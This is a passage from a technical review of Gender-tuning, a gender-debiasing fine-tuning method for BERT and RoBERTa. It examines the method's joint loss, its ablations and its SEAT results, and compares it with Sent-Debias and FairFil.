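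CoLA is harder to perturb correctly because its labels depend on grammar. For example, it labels "John arranged for himself to get the prize" as acceptable. If "himself" is on the list, the program masks it and leaves "John". The model will most likely restore "himself", but if it predicts "herself", the sentence becomes unacceptable by the usual standard and keeps the label "acceptable". Neutral pronouns can cause a similar error, such as changing "He likes tea" to "They likes tea". A masked language model should seldom make this mistake, because it uses the verb "likes" as context when predicting the pronoun.

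Because the model is good at producing normal English, it can correct an ungrammatical sentence and make its label wrong. Suppose a linguist's example sentence, "The king praised herself", is labelled "unacceptable". If the program masks "king" and the model predicts "queen" from "herself", the sentence becomes acceptable but keeps its old label. The better the model is at filling gaps, the more often it will correct sentences whose only error involves a gender word. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues sorted replacements by gender but did not count wrong labels, so it is unknown how often this happens in CoLA.

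In QNLI, each question has to stay consistent with the Wikipedia sentence paired with it. Suppose a question asks which organ produces testosterone, and the sentence gives the answer. "Testosterone" is on the Hugging Face list, so the program would mask it in both. If the model fills one gap with "testosterone" and the other with "insulin", the sentence no longer answers the question, but the pair keeps its positive label.

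Qian and colleagues describe a similar case from a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. "John saw his uncle" does not follow from "John saw his aunt", but it does once "aunt" becomes "uncle". They also changed the QNLI question "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" to ask about women. The label stayed correct only because the paired sentence had nothing to do with population. A sentence giving the city's population would have answered the original question but not the new one.

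To find out how common such errors are, Qian and colleagues asked one expert to label 25 altered examples from each task. The expert agreed with the original label on all 25 from SST-2, all 25 from CoLA and 21 of 25 from QNLI. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to examples that were mislabelled before the change. These results are reassuring, but the samples are small. If one label in ten were wrong, a sample of 25 would still contain no errors about 7% of the time. The altered sentences also came from a model trained on human rewrites to change all references to a person together. It turned the CoLA sentence above into "Joanne arranged for herself to get the prize", which Gender-tuning could not do without masking the name. Gender-tuning's error rate on CoLA and QNLI is therefore probably higher.

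Agreement would cause much more trouble in languages with grammatical gender. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues tested only English, where few words besides pronouns and some nouns change with a person's gender. In Italian, articles and adjectives change as well. In "La maestra è stanca" ("The teacher is tired"), "la", "maestra" and "stanca" are all feminine. If the program masks only "maestra", the other two words still point to a woman, so the model will probably put "maestra" back. If it writes "maestro" instead, the sentence is ungrammatical. A version for Italian would have to change the noun and every word that agrees with it together.

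## How the prediction loss and the classification loss are combined

Gender-tuning's joint loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses. The perturbation loss comes from the hidden gender words, and the fine-tuning loss from the label that the classifier predicts for the altered sentence:

L_joint = α × L_perturb + (1 − α) × L_fine-tuning

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.7 for all three tasks, which gives the loss for predicting hidden words a weight of 0.7 and the classification loss a weight of 0.3.

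### The training step

The pseudocode follows the paper's description and fills in missing details with standard practice for masked language models, such as using the original word as the correct answer for each gap.

```
repeat for 3 epochs:
    for each batch of sentences x with labels y:
        for each sentence x in the batch:
            find the gender words in x
            if there are none:
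                x_new = x
            else:
                hide every gender word in x
                p = the MLM's word probabilities for each gap
                word loss = -ln p(original word), for each gap
                x_new = x with a word chosen from p in each gap
            label loss = -ln (classifier's probability of y, given x_new)

        L_perturb     = mean of the word losses
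        L_fine-tuning = mean of the label losses
        L_joint       = 0.7 * L_perturb + 0.3 * L_fine-tuning
        shift the parameters to lower L_joint
```

The other settings are typical for fine-tuning, with three epochs, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8, 16 or 32. Devlin and colleagues also used three epochs, with batches of 32 and a learning rate between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. All the Gender-tuning experiments ran on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues do not give the final batch size for each task, although it strongly affects the number of updates. On SST-2, three epochs take about 6,300 updates with batches of 32 and about 25,000 with batches of 8.

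Gender words are rare, so each one has more influence on training than the 70% weight on the prediction loss suggests. Going by Qian and colleagues' figures, about one SST-2 sentence in ten contains a gender word, so a batch of 32 has about three such sentences. If each has one gender word, three hidden words share 70% of the weight and 32 labels share the other 30%, so each hidden word counts about 25 times as much as each label. With batches of 8, about 43% of the batches would contain no gender word, and only the labels would affect training in those batches.

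Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, combined a word-prediction loss and a classification loss with the same formula but used a much smaller α, 0.0001, because the word loss is usually much larger. Gender-tuning gives the word loss about 23,000 times as much weight, relative to the classification loss, as their method does. Their method learns from as few as ten labelled examples, so its best α may not suit Gender-tuning. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues found that α values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best for Mask-tuning, the related method that hides random words.

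### One encoder or two

It is unclear whether the masked language model and the classifier share an encoder. This determines how the perturbation loss can affect the classifier.

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the slope of the loss as that parameter changes. The classification loss depends on the word in the gap, but the choice of that word has no useful slope. A tiny change in the parameters might raise the probability of "she" from 0.40 to 0.41, but the program would usually still pick the same word. The classification loss therefore can't be used to train the masked language model to pick a better word.

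Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) dealt with the same obstacle in *ELECTRA*, a pre-training method of similar design. A small masked language model fills gaps in a sentence, and a second model classifies each word as original or replaced. *ELECTRA* adds the two losses but does not pass the second model's loss back through the choice of words. Clark and colleagues also tried to get around the obstacle with reinforcement learning, which rewards the first model for its choices, but this worked less well than ordinary training. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues mention no workaround of this kind.

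If Gender-tuning uses two separate encoders, each loss trains only its own model. The perturbation loss can then affect the classifier only by changing which words appear in its training sentences. α would hardly matter, because it would only scale each model's loss by a constant, and Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, largely cancels this out. If there is one shared encoder, both losses train the same parameters and α sets their relative weight.

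A shared encoder seems more likely. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues write that a version trained only on the label loss cannot update the masked language model when the classifier is correct. This implies that it can when the classifier is wrong, and without a workaround the label loss can update the masked language model only through shared parameters. In ELECTRA, sharing made little difference to task performance, with an average GLUE score of 83.6 for separate models and 84.4 for fully shared ones. Sharing could matter more for SEAT, which measures the encoder's vectors directly.

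### What the perturbation loss rewards

Three cases with invented probabilities show how the joint loss behaves. In each, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, so the fine-tuning loss is 0.05 and adds only 0.015 to the joint loss.

| Replacement | Probability of the original word | Perturbation loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "actress" becomes "trauma" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 2.75 |
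| "he" becomes "she" | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| "he" stays "he" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The loss is lowest when the model restores the original word, which leaves the sentence unchanged. Swapping the gender makes the loss about eight times as high. If the original word is the target, as in BERT's pre-training, the perturbation loss therefore discourages the perturbation.

The word that the program puts in the gap has no effect on this loss. In the middle case, the perturbation loss would still be 1.05 if "he" became "they" or "trauma", because the formula contains only the probability of "he". Cross-entropy does not measure closeness in meaning, although Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues write that changing "angry black actor" to "angry black woman" raises the loss because "woman" and "actor" are not close in meaning. The loss is high here if the model gave "actor" a low probability, and training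 then makes "actor" more likely. This discourages "angry black person" just as much as it discourages the stereotype.

They also report that the perturbation loss is close to zero when the model replaces a gender word with the unknown-word marker, which does not fit the standard target. If the program picks the most likely word, the marker must be at least as probable as the original word, so the original word has a probability of at most 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.69. A program that draws words at random according to their probabilities could pick the marker even when the original word had a probability near 1, but this would be rare.

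The description of Mask-tuning has the same problem. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues count the change from "quintet of actresses" to "group of actresses" as a correct prediction with a loss near zero, although "quintet" was the hidden word. They may have loosely called any suitable word correct, or their code may use a different target, such as the word the model has just predicted. That target would explain the low loss for a confidently predicted marker, but it would only reinforce the model's existing predictions, including stereotyped ones. Training towards either the hidden word or the model's own prediction does not favour a change of gender.

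When the target is the original word, training moves the model towards the proportions in the task's own text. *FairDistillation* (2022) points out that restoring missing words relies on which words occur together, so the model can pick up stereotypes from that text as it did in pre-training.

*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) used this effect deliberately to create strongly biased versions of BERT for study. BERT was trained to fill gaps in stereotyped text, with gender words and the words associated with them hidden more often than other words. The same procedure on anti-stereotyped text produced a model with the opposite bias. The perturbation loss should therefore strengthen or weaken a stereotype depending on how the task's sentences compare with the text BERT has already learned from. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues did not make this comparison for their three datasets.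 A loss meant to break the association could use a different target, such as the opposite-gender word, as some other methods do.

One result from Mask-tuning is evidence against the idea that the joint loss rewards restoring hidden words. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues checked 200 training sentences from each of three datasets and found that a masked language model alone restored the hidden word in 76% of them, compared with only 37% under joint training. If the joint loss rewarded restoring words, the share should have stayed the same or risen. Perhaps learning the labels disturbed the shared encoder's word predictions faster than the word loss could correct them. However, the hidden words were random, and there is no such comparison for gender words.

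### Do wrong classifications keep the bias out?

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues rely on the joint loss to keep the classifier from learning bias from identical and same-gender replacements. As evidence, they report that in a sample of 300 sentences, the classifier was wrong on 60% of the identical replacements (about 52 of 87) and 75% of the same-gender ones (about 16 of 21). The joint loss on those sentences therefore stayed large, and they went back for more training.

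Such error rates are hard to believe for a trained classifier. With two labels, an error rate of 60% is worse than random guessing. An identical replacement leaves the sentence unchanged, and the finished BERT classifier labels about 92% of SST-2's evaluation sentences correctly. At that rate it would misclassify about 7 of the 87 sentences, and probably fewer, since it has trained on them.

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues most likely checked the classifier at the very start of training, when its output layer still had random weights. A classifier in that state gets about half of all sentences wrong, whatever the replacement. The 60% and 75% would then not be evidence of how the method treats biased replacements. Error rates for neutral and opposite-gender replacements would help settle this, but the paper does not report them.

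Even when the classifier is wrong, the update does not counteract the bias. Suppose the model restores "he" with a probability of 0.90 and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.30. The joint loss is 0.43, of which 0.36 comes from the label. Training pushes the classifier to give the original label to the original sentence, including its gender word, just as ordinary fine-tuning would. Training also uses every sentence again in the next epoch, regardless of its loss.

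### Training without the joint loss

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues ran two ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a method to find out what that part contributes. In one, they trained the model to predict the hidden gender words and then fine-tuned it on the task. In the other, they still altered the sentences but trained on the classification loss alone, which is the same as setting α to zero.

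The table gives the average absolute SEAT effect sizes. An arrow marks an ablation that scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, which suggests that it is more biased.

| Model and task | Separate training | Classification loss alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.318 ↑ | 0.395 ↑ | 0.176 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.551 ↑ | 0.406 ↑ | 0.096 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.383 ↑ | 0.168 | 0.091 |
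| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.616 | 0.596 | 0.461 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.273 ↑ | 0.518 ↑ | 0.166 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.265 | 0.331 | 0.230 |

The full method has the lowest bias score in every row. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues also write that the two ablations "magnify the bias scores noticeably". This is true in every case compared with the full method, but in only 7 of 12 cases compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and five of those 7 are with BERT. With RoBERTa, both ablations scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on CoLA and lower on the other two tasks.

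The results for the classification loss alone fit the method's rationale least well. This version still replaces gender words and keeps the labels, which is supposed to break the link between gender words and their surroundings. Yet it beat ordinary fine-tuning in only three of six cases, and only BERT's score on QNLI fell by much, from 0.365 to 0.168. Replacing gender words does not seem to lower SEAT scores reliably without the perturbation loss.

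This ablation may also change the replacement words. If the encoder is shared, learning the labels changes the model's word predictions, and without the perturbation loss nothing keeps those predictions sensible. The classifier may then have trained on worse sentences than in the full method. A fairer test would use a frozen copy of the pre-trained model to choose the replacement words in both versions.

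In the second stage of separate training, the model apparently learns the task from the original sentences, so the classifier is never trained on changed gender words. A high SEAT score could therefore come from the separation of the two stages or from the missing perturbation. In the corresponding ablation for Mask-tuning, Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues used altered sentences in the second stage, which better isolates the effect of the separation.

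Separate training gave better task scores than the full method in five of six cases. For example, BERT scored 92.88 on SST-2 with separate training and 92.10 with the full method, while RoBERTa scored 62.11 and 58.54 on CoLA. The exception was BERT on CoLA, which scored 56.32 with separate training and 56.60 with the full method.

### Why the joint loss might help

The full method performed better even though its perturbation loss seems to reward the wrong thing. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues did not test why, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

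Some of the full method's lead may come from luck or selection. If the three versions were equally good and each had a single run, the full method would come first in all six rows only once in 729 times. But Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues tried nine values of α and do not say whether they chose the best one by task score or by SEAT score. If they used SEAT and picked the best of nine equally good runs for each model and task, the full method would lead in all six rows about 30% of the time. However, 0.7 was best on all three tasks, which counts against this explanation because the same value would rarely come out best three times by chance.

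SEAT scores are noisy enough to be a concern. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pre-trained five copies of BERT-base that differed only in their random seed. On some SEAT tests, different copies led to opposite conclusions, even though their SST-2 accuracy barely varied (91.2 ± 0.3). The ablations presumably all started from the same pre-trained BERT or RoBERTa, so they may vary less. *GRADIEND* (2025) reports a SEAT gender score of 0.24 ± 0.29 for GPT-2, a decoder model. It estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data. Part of that uncertainty would cancel out when two models are compared on the same test, but a gap such as RoBERTa's 0.230 against 0.265 on QNLI is too small to mean much.

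Mask-tuning provides better evidence that a joint loss has a real effect, though on accuracy rather than bias. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. Mask-tuning scored 69.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over five random seeds. Separate training scored 55.6% and the classification loss alone scored 50.5%, and gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

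Another possible explanation is that word prediction protects what the encoder learned before fine-tuning. Chronopoulou, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Transfer Learning from Pretrained Language Models*, added a language-modelling loss to fine-tuning for this purpose, and Schick and Schütze adopted the idea. This would explain why separate training did worse, since nothing protects the encoder during its second stage. But the pre-trained BERT has an average SEAT score of 0.354, far above the full method's scores, so staying close to it should not remove gender associations. Hiding random words should also protect the encoder, yet it raised BERT's SEAT score on SST-2 and CoLA in the Gender-tuning experiments. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) also gives a more general reason for doubt. It reports that forgetting affected mainly the top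 layers and that there is no clear reason why a fine-tuned model should need to stay good at predicting masked words.

Joint training might instead produce more varied sentences. In the Mask-tuning check, the model replaced the hidden word with a different but plausible one in 60% of the sentences, compared with 18% for the masked language model alone. If joint training has the same effect on gender words, the classifier is trained on the same review with "he", "she" and "they" in different epochs, always with the same label, and is less likely to learn a connection between gender and the rest of the sentence. This fits the ablations better than the forgetting hypothesis does, because the classifier apparently receives no altered sentences in separate training. If this explanation is right, the method works because the model fails to do what the perturbation loss rewards. Counting the replaced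 gender words in each epoch, with and without the perturbation loss, would be a simple way to test it.

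## Two methods that correct the sentence embedding: Sent-Debias and FairFil

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues compared Gender-tuning with two older methods, Sent-Debias (2020) and FairFil (2021). Both correct the sentence embedding after the encoder produces it and leave the task's training sentences unchanged. Sent-Debias subtracts part of the embedding, while FairFil passes the embedding through a small neural network.

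### How Sent-Debias finds and removes a gender direction

Sent-Debias adapts Hard-Debias, a 2016 method for static word vectors. Hard-Debias takes the direction in which pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ most and removes it from the vectors of words that should be neutral. BERT's vectors depend on the whole sentence, so Liang and colleagues needed pairs of sentences instead.

Sent-Debias starts with ten word pairs, which include pronouns (he/she), family words (father/mother) and one pair of names (John/Mary). It takes sentences containing any of these words from five text collections: Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* and transcripts of video reviews. It then swaps in the word's partner to make a second version of each sentence. For example, "and his family is, like, incredibly confused" is paired with "and her family is, like, incredibly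 confused".

The encoder turns both versions into vectors. The method subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its vectors, which leaves only the difference within the pair. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the resulting vectors vary most. The top few directions form the gender subspace.

The formula that Liang and colleagues print subtracts the mean of all masculine sentences from each masculine one, and the mean of all feminine sentences from each feminine one, instead of subtracting each pair's midpoint. Suppose the first number in each vector encodes gender and the second encodes topic. "He is coding" is (1, 5), "She is coding" is (−1, 5), and the matching sentences about a playground are (1, −5) and (−1, −5). Subtracting the pair midpoints leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so PCA finds the gender direction. Subtracting the masculine and feminine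 means leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5), so PCA would find the topic direction, and the method would delete the topic.

This is probably a misprint, since the paper's pseudocode has a different subscript. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) also gives the formula for Hard-Debias, which uses the pair midpoints.

With a single gender direction v of length 1, the correction of an embedding h is:

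corrected h = h − (h · v) v

If h = (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product h · v is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.46. The projection of h on v is therefore 0.46 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.276, 0.368, 0). Subtracting it from h gives (0.224, −0.168, 0.7), which is at right angles to v. If the subspace has several directions, the method subtracts one projection for each.

Suppose the other version of the sentence has the embedding (−0.1, −0.6, 0.7), which differs from h only along v. Its corrected embedding is also (0.224, −0.168, 0.7), so a classifier could no longer tell the two versions apart. If the third number had been 0.6 instead of 0.7, the correction would not have removed that difference.

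Hard-Debias has a second step that places the two words of each pair at equal distances from the neutral words. Liang and colleagues skipped it because nobody can list all the sentences that would need it. They also had no practical way to separate neutral sentences from those that are properly about gender, so they corrected every sentence. They acknowledge that gender should stay in a sentence like "she gave birth to me", and that removing it could hurt performance on tasks with many such sentences.

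### The assumption that gender bias is linear

Subtracting a projection removes all gender information only if that information lies entirely in the chosen directions and those directions are the same for every sentence. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the second condition holds. Cheng and colleagues, who developed FairFil, call it a strong assumption that the bias is linear.

Vargas and Cotterell tested the assumption on static word vectors. They built non-linear versions of Hard-Debias, which can remove curved patterns as well as straight directions, and compared them with the original on association tests, stereotyped professions and word similarity. The non-linear versions did no better, so they concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias. But the linear and non-linear versions could perform equally well and both leave some bias behind. The result also may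 not hold for BERT's sentence embeddings, which are more complex than static word vectors.

Gender information can easily survive a linear correction. Suppose that, after the subtraction, half the masculine sentences lie at −1 and half at +1 along some other direction, while the feminine sentences lie at 0. The two groups have the same mean, and no single cut-off separates them, but the rule "feminine if close to zero" identifies every sentence correctly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, note that linear methods usually remove very few dimensions and that non-linear predictors can still recover the concept. Their method also uses a projection, but it lets the user choose how many dimensions to remove and looks for those whose removal makes the masculine and feminine vectors hardest to distinguish. Removing more dimensions hides gender better but also loses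 more of the sentence's other content.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained a non-linear network to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of online biographies. Afterwards, one classifier guessed the person's gender correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance level on this dataset, while another still picked the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time. Gender and profession are therefore largely separable, but separating them took more than subtracting a gender component from the embeddings.

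SEAT would miss much of what a linear correction leaves behind, because the test is itself linear. It measures a sentence's association with career over family as the difference between two mean cosines, which equals the projection of the sentence's vector, scaled to length 1, on a single direction from the family sentences to the career sentences. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, it would find no difference between the groups. SEAT therefore favors Sent-Debias, which removes the kind of association that the test can detect.

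### Why fine-tuning makes the direction out of date

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the direction that separates "he" sentences from "she" sentences changes too. Suppose this direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 0.6, 0.8) afterwards. The dot product of the two is 0.48, so subtracting the component along the old direction leaves √(1 − 0.48²), or about 88%, of the length of the gender difference. The subtraction also removes whatever else the fine-tuned model now encodes along that direction, which may be useful for the task.

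Liang and colleagues therefore re-encoded the sentence pairs and reran PCA for each fine-tuned model. They applied the correction just before the classification layer and trained a linear classifier on the corrected embeddings. They left open whether a correction could be made to last through fine-tuning.

### How FairFil trains a filter

FairFil replaces the subtraction with a learned filter. The filter is a single fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If the output has 768 numbers, like the input, the filter has about 590,000 parameters, roughly 0.5% of BERT-base's total. BERT stays frozen while the filter is trained.

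Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on 183,060 sentences from the same five collections and used the same word pairs as Sent-Debias. For each sentence they made a gender-swapped copy, such as "She is good at playing her basketball" for "He is good at playing his basketball". BERT encoded both sentences, and the filter turned each embedding into a filtered vector. They trained it for ten epochs with batches of 128 sentences, or about 14,300 updates.

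The first loss term, InfoNCE, rewards the filter for keeping what a sentence and its copy have in common. A second small network gives every combination of a sentence and a copy a positive matching score, and the term compares the right copy with the average:

InfoNCE = batch average of ln (score of the sentence's own copy / mean score of all copies in the batch)

In a batch of four, suppose a sentence's own copy scores 9 and the other three copies score 1 each. The mean score is 3, so the sentence contributes ln(9/3), or 1.10. If all four copies had the same score, it would contribute zero. To raise this value, the filter has to keep the details that distinguish one sentence from another, such as the basketball.

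InfoNCE could reward the filter for keeping gender, although Cheng and colleagues expect the filter to remove it because the two versions of a sentence don't share it. Each copy always has the opposite gender to its original, so knowing that a sentence is masculine helps rule out every masculine candidate. The effect is probably weak, since the rest of the sentence usually identifies the right copy.

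The second term, CLUB, penalises gender information directly. A third network, q, tries to predict the embedding of the sentence's gender word from the filtered vector:

CLUB = batch average of [ln q(own gender word) − mean of ln q(each gender word in the batch)]

To simplify, take a batch with one "he" sentence and one "she" sentence and treat q as giving ordinary probabilities. If q gives the right word 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2 in both cases, CLUB is 0.69. If it gives both words 0.5, CLUB is zero, because the filtered vector contains nothing that helps q. The filter's full loss is:

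loss = −InfoNCE + β × CLUB

The weight β sets how much removing gender information counts in training. Training alternates between improving q's predictions and adjusting the filter to make them harder. A low CLUB value is good evidence that the filter removed gender information only if q is a good predictor, since a weak one would also fail on a vector that contained a lot of it.

Cheng and colleagues trained the filter once, on pre-trained BERT. For each task, they then fine-tuned BERT with the filter on top and kept the filter's parameters fixed. This avoids recomputing the correction, but the filter may go out of date just as a gender direction does. The task loss also does not penalize BERT for encoding gender in a form that passes through the filter.

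### Results on pre-trained BERT

The table gives the absolute SEAT effect sizes that Cheng and colleagues report for pre-trained BERT. They took the Sent-Debias column from the original paper.

| Test | Original | Sent-Debias | FairFil without CLUB | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career/family | 0.477 | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.182 |
| Terms, career/family | 0.108 | 0.437 | 0.086 | 0.076 |
| Terms, math/arts | 0.253 | 0.194 | 0.133 | 0.124 |
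| Names, math/arts | 0.254 | 0.194 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| Terms, science/arts | 0.399 | 0.075 | 0.218 | 0.204 |
| Names, science/arts | 0.636 | 0.540 | 0.320 | 0.235 |
| Average | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |

Sent-Debias lowered five of the six scores and quadrupled the other. When their signs are kept, the six scores average 0.053, down from 0.354 before the correction. The overall tilt towards the stereotype nearly disappeared, but individual tests still deviated in both directions. Some scores stayed large, which shows that the estimated subspace did not contain everything SEAT measures. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* found a drop of similar relative size in the average that ignores signs, from a higher starting point of 0.620 to 0.434.

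FairFil lowered all six scores and beat Sent-Debias on four of them. Its average score was 0.150. An encoder with no gender association would get about the same average by chance if the test sentences are treated as independent, so SEAT could hardly show any further improvement. The average was already 0.179 without CLUB, so most of the reduction came from InfoNCE.

Cheng and colleagues released no code, so *MABEL* used a re-implementation without CLUB. Over repeated runs, the re-implementation averaged 0.188, close to the original 0.179, but its scores on individual tests were often far from the original ones. It scored 0.530 instead of 0.320 on the science/arts test with names, and 0.055 instead of 0.218 on the one with terms. Its score on the career/family test with names had a standard deviation of 0.147 between runs. If the six tests vary independently, the average has a standard deviation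 of about 0.04, more than the 0.029 that CLUB appears to contribute. FairFil's lead of 0.106 over Sent-Debias is harder to explain by this variation.

Liang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of sentences matters. On pre-trained BERT, the average score was 0.298 with simple templates such as "This is a man" and 0.256 with natural sentences. Their word-level baselines did far worse, at 0.565 and 0.861. But these baselines average the vectors of single words, and the paper does not give the starting scores of those embeddings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of correcting whole sentences.

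To vary the number of templates, they split 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts and tried every combination of parts on fine-tuned BERT. More templates generally gave lower scores, although the improvement soon levelled off on QNLI. They also report that the results became more stable with more templates, but this is partly due to the design, because larger combinations overlap more. Any two different sets of four parts share three of them, and only one set contains all five.

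In another experiment, they kept the number of templates at 1,080 and drew them from one to four kinds of text. Scores again tended to fall as the variety increased, which supports the idea that templates from a single source give a gender direction tied to that source. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment that varied the number of sentences, testing both Sent-Debias and FairFil with five runs at each size. Both methods improved with more data, and FairFil did better with only a fifth of the sentences.

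### The designs compared with Gender-tuning

| | Sent-Debias | FairFil | Gender-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The sentence embedding, by subtraction | The sentence embedding, through a trained filter | The training sentences and the encoder's parameters |
| When | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning; the filter then stays fixed | During fine-tuning |
| Text needed besides the task's data | Sentences from five collections | 183,060 sentences from the same collections | None |
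| Gender words needed | Ten matched pairs | The same ten pairs | Two lists of 223 words, which need not match |
| What to redo for a new task | Encode the sentence pairs, run PCA, train a classifier on the corrected embeddings | Fine-tune BERT with the existing filter on top | The whole method, in place of ordinary fine-tuning |

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues write that methods that correct embeddings need some training before the model is fine-tuned. This is true of FairFil, but Liang and colleagues applied Sent-Debias to the three tasks after fine-tuning and trained only the final classifier. Most of the extra work in Sent-Debias comes from the additional text it needs and the repeated PCA.

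Gender-tuning needs the least preparation, and the finished model runs like any other fine-tuned BERT, with no subtraction or filter to apply to each new sentence. But it requires training the encoder. A team that receives embeddings from a supplier, without access to the model's parameters, could still apply Sent-Debias or train a filter.

The two older methods also correct only the sentence embedding, at least as first published. A coreference system works with the vectors of individual words, so the correction would not affect it. Gender-tuning changes the encoder's parameters and can therefore improve or worsen those vectors too.

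## What the experiments on BERT and RoBERTa found

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues applied Gender-tuning to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SST-2, CoLA and QNLI and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. As a control, they ran a version that replaces a random 5% of the tokens in each sentence instead of the gender words. The table gives the average absolute SEAT effect size for each version, and for Sent-Debias and FairFil, which have results only for BERT.

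| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sent-Debias | FairFil | Random masking | Gender-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.182 | 0.331 | 0.176 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.120 | 0.343 | 0.096 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.630 | – | – | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.210 | – | – | 0.201 | 0.166 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.350 | – | – | 0.290 | 0.230 |

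Gender-tuning has the lowest average in every row. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, its averages are 40%, 47% and 75% lower for BERT and 27%, 21% and 34% lower for RoBERTa.

Gender-tuning's average SEAT score is better than FairFil's by 0.006 on SST-2, 0.024 on CoLA and 0.131 on QNLI. Only the QNLI gap is clearly larger than chance variation, since the average for FairFil, as re-implemented in *MABEL*, has a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 between runs. Gender-tuning's averages on CoLA and QNLI are also below the chance level of about 0.14, where SEAT can't usefully rank methods.

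### The six tests behind each average

The next table shows each test's score after ordinary fine-tuning and after Gender-tuning. An upward arrow marks a test on which Gender-tuning did worse.

| Test | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, CoLA | BERT, QNLI | RoBERTa, SST-2 | RoBERTa, CoLA | RoBERTa, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career/family | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.009 → 0.09 ↑ | 0.26 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.14 ↑ | 0.29 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.17 ↑ |
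| Terms, career/family | 0.01 → 0.16 ↑ | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.04 | 0.33 → 0.01 | 0.26 → 0.00 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Terms, math/arts | 0.21 → 0.39 ↑ | 0.26 → 0.08 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 1.32 → 0.57 | 0.06 → 0.15 ↑ | 0.53 → 0.09 |
| Names, math/arts | 1.15 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.24 ↑ | 0.58 → 0.16 | 1.34 → 1.11 | 0.06 → 0.07 ↑ | 0.48 → 0.03 |
| Terms, science/arts | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.21 ↑ | 0.25 → 0.47 ↑ | 0.32 → 0.70 ↑ | 0.47 → 0.53 ↑ |
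| Names, science/arts | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.07 ↑ | 0.52 → 0.04 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.52 ↑ |

On SST-2, BERT's whole improvement comes from the math/arts test with names, which fell from 1.15 to 0.31. The average of the other five tests rose from 0.114 to 0.150. (With three-decimal scores, the first figure is 0.118.)

On CoLA, BERT's scores fell on all three tests with gender terms and rose on all three with given names. This split may be a coincidence, because BERT showed the opposite pattern on SST-2, where the average fell from 0.47 to 0.15 for names and rose from 0.11 to 0.21 for terms. RoBERTa on CoLA also improved on names and got worse on terms. *What Changed?* suggests that tests based on names may miss the effect of debiasing methods that target pronouns. This could explain BERT's results on CoLA, since Gender-tuning's word lists appear to contain no given names,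 but it doesn't explain the two opposite results.

The results for BERT are strongest on QNLI, where scores fell sharply on most tests and rose on only one. However, the scores that fell probably didn't reflect stereotypes, since all six associations ran opposite to the stereotypes in Liang and colleagues' signed results for ordinary fine-tuning. Bringing those scores closer to zero still makes the encoder more neutral, but it doesn't show that the method weakens the usual stereotypes. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues report only absolute values, so the direction of the remaining associations is unknown.

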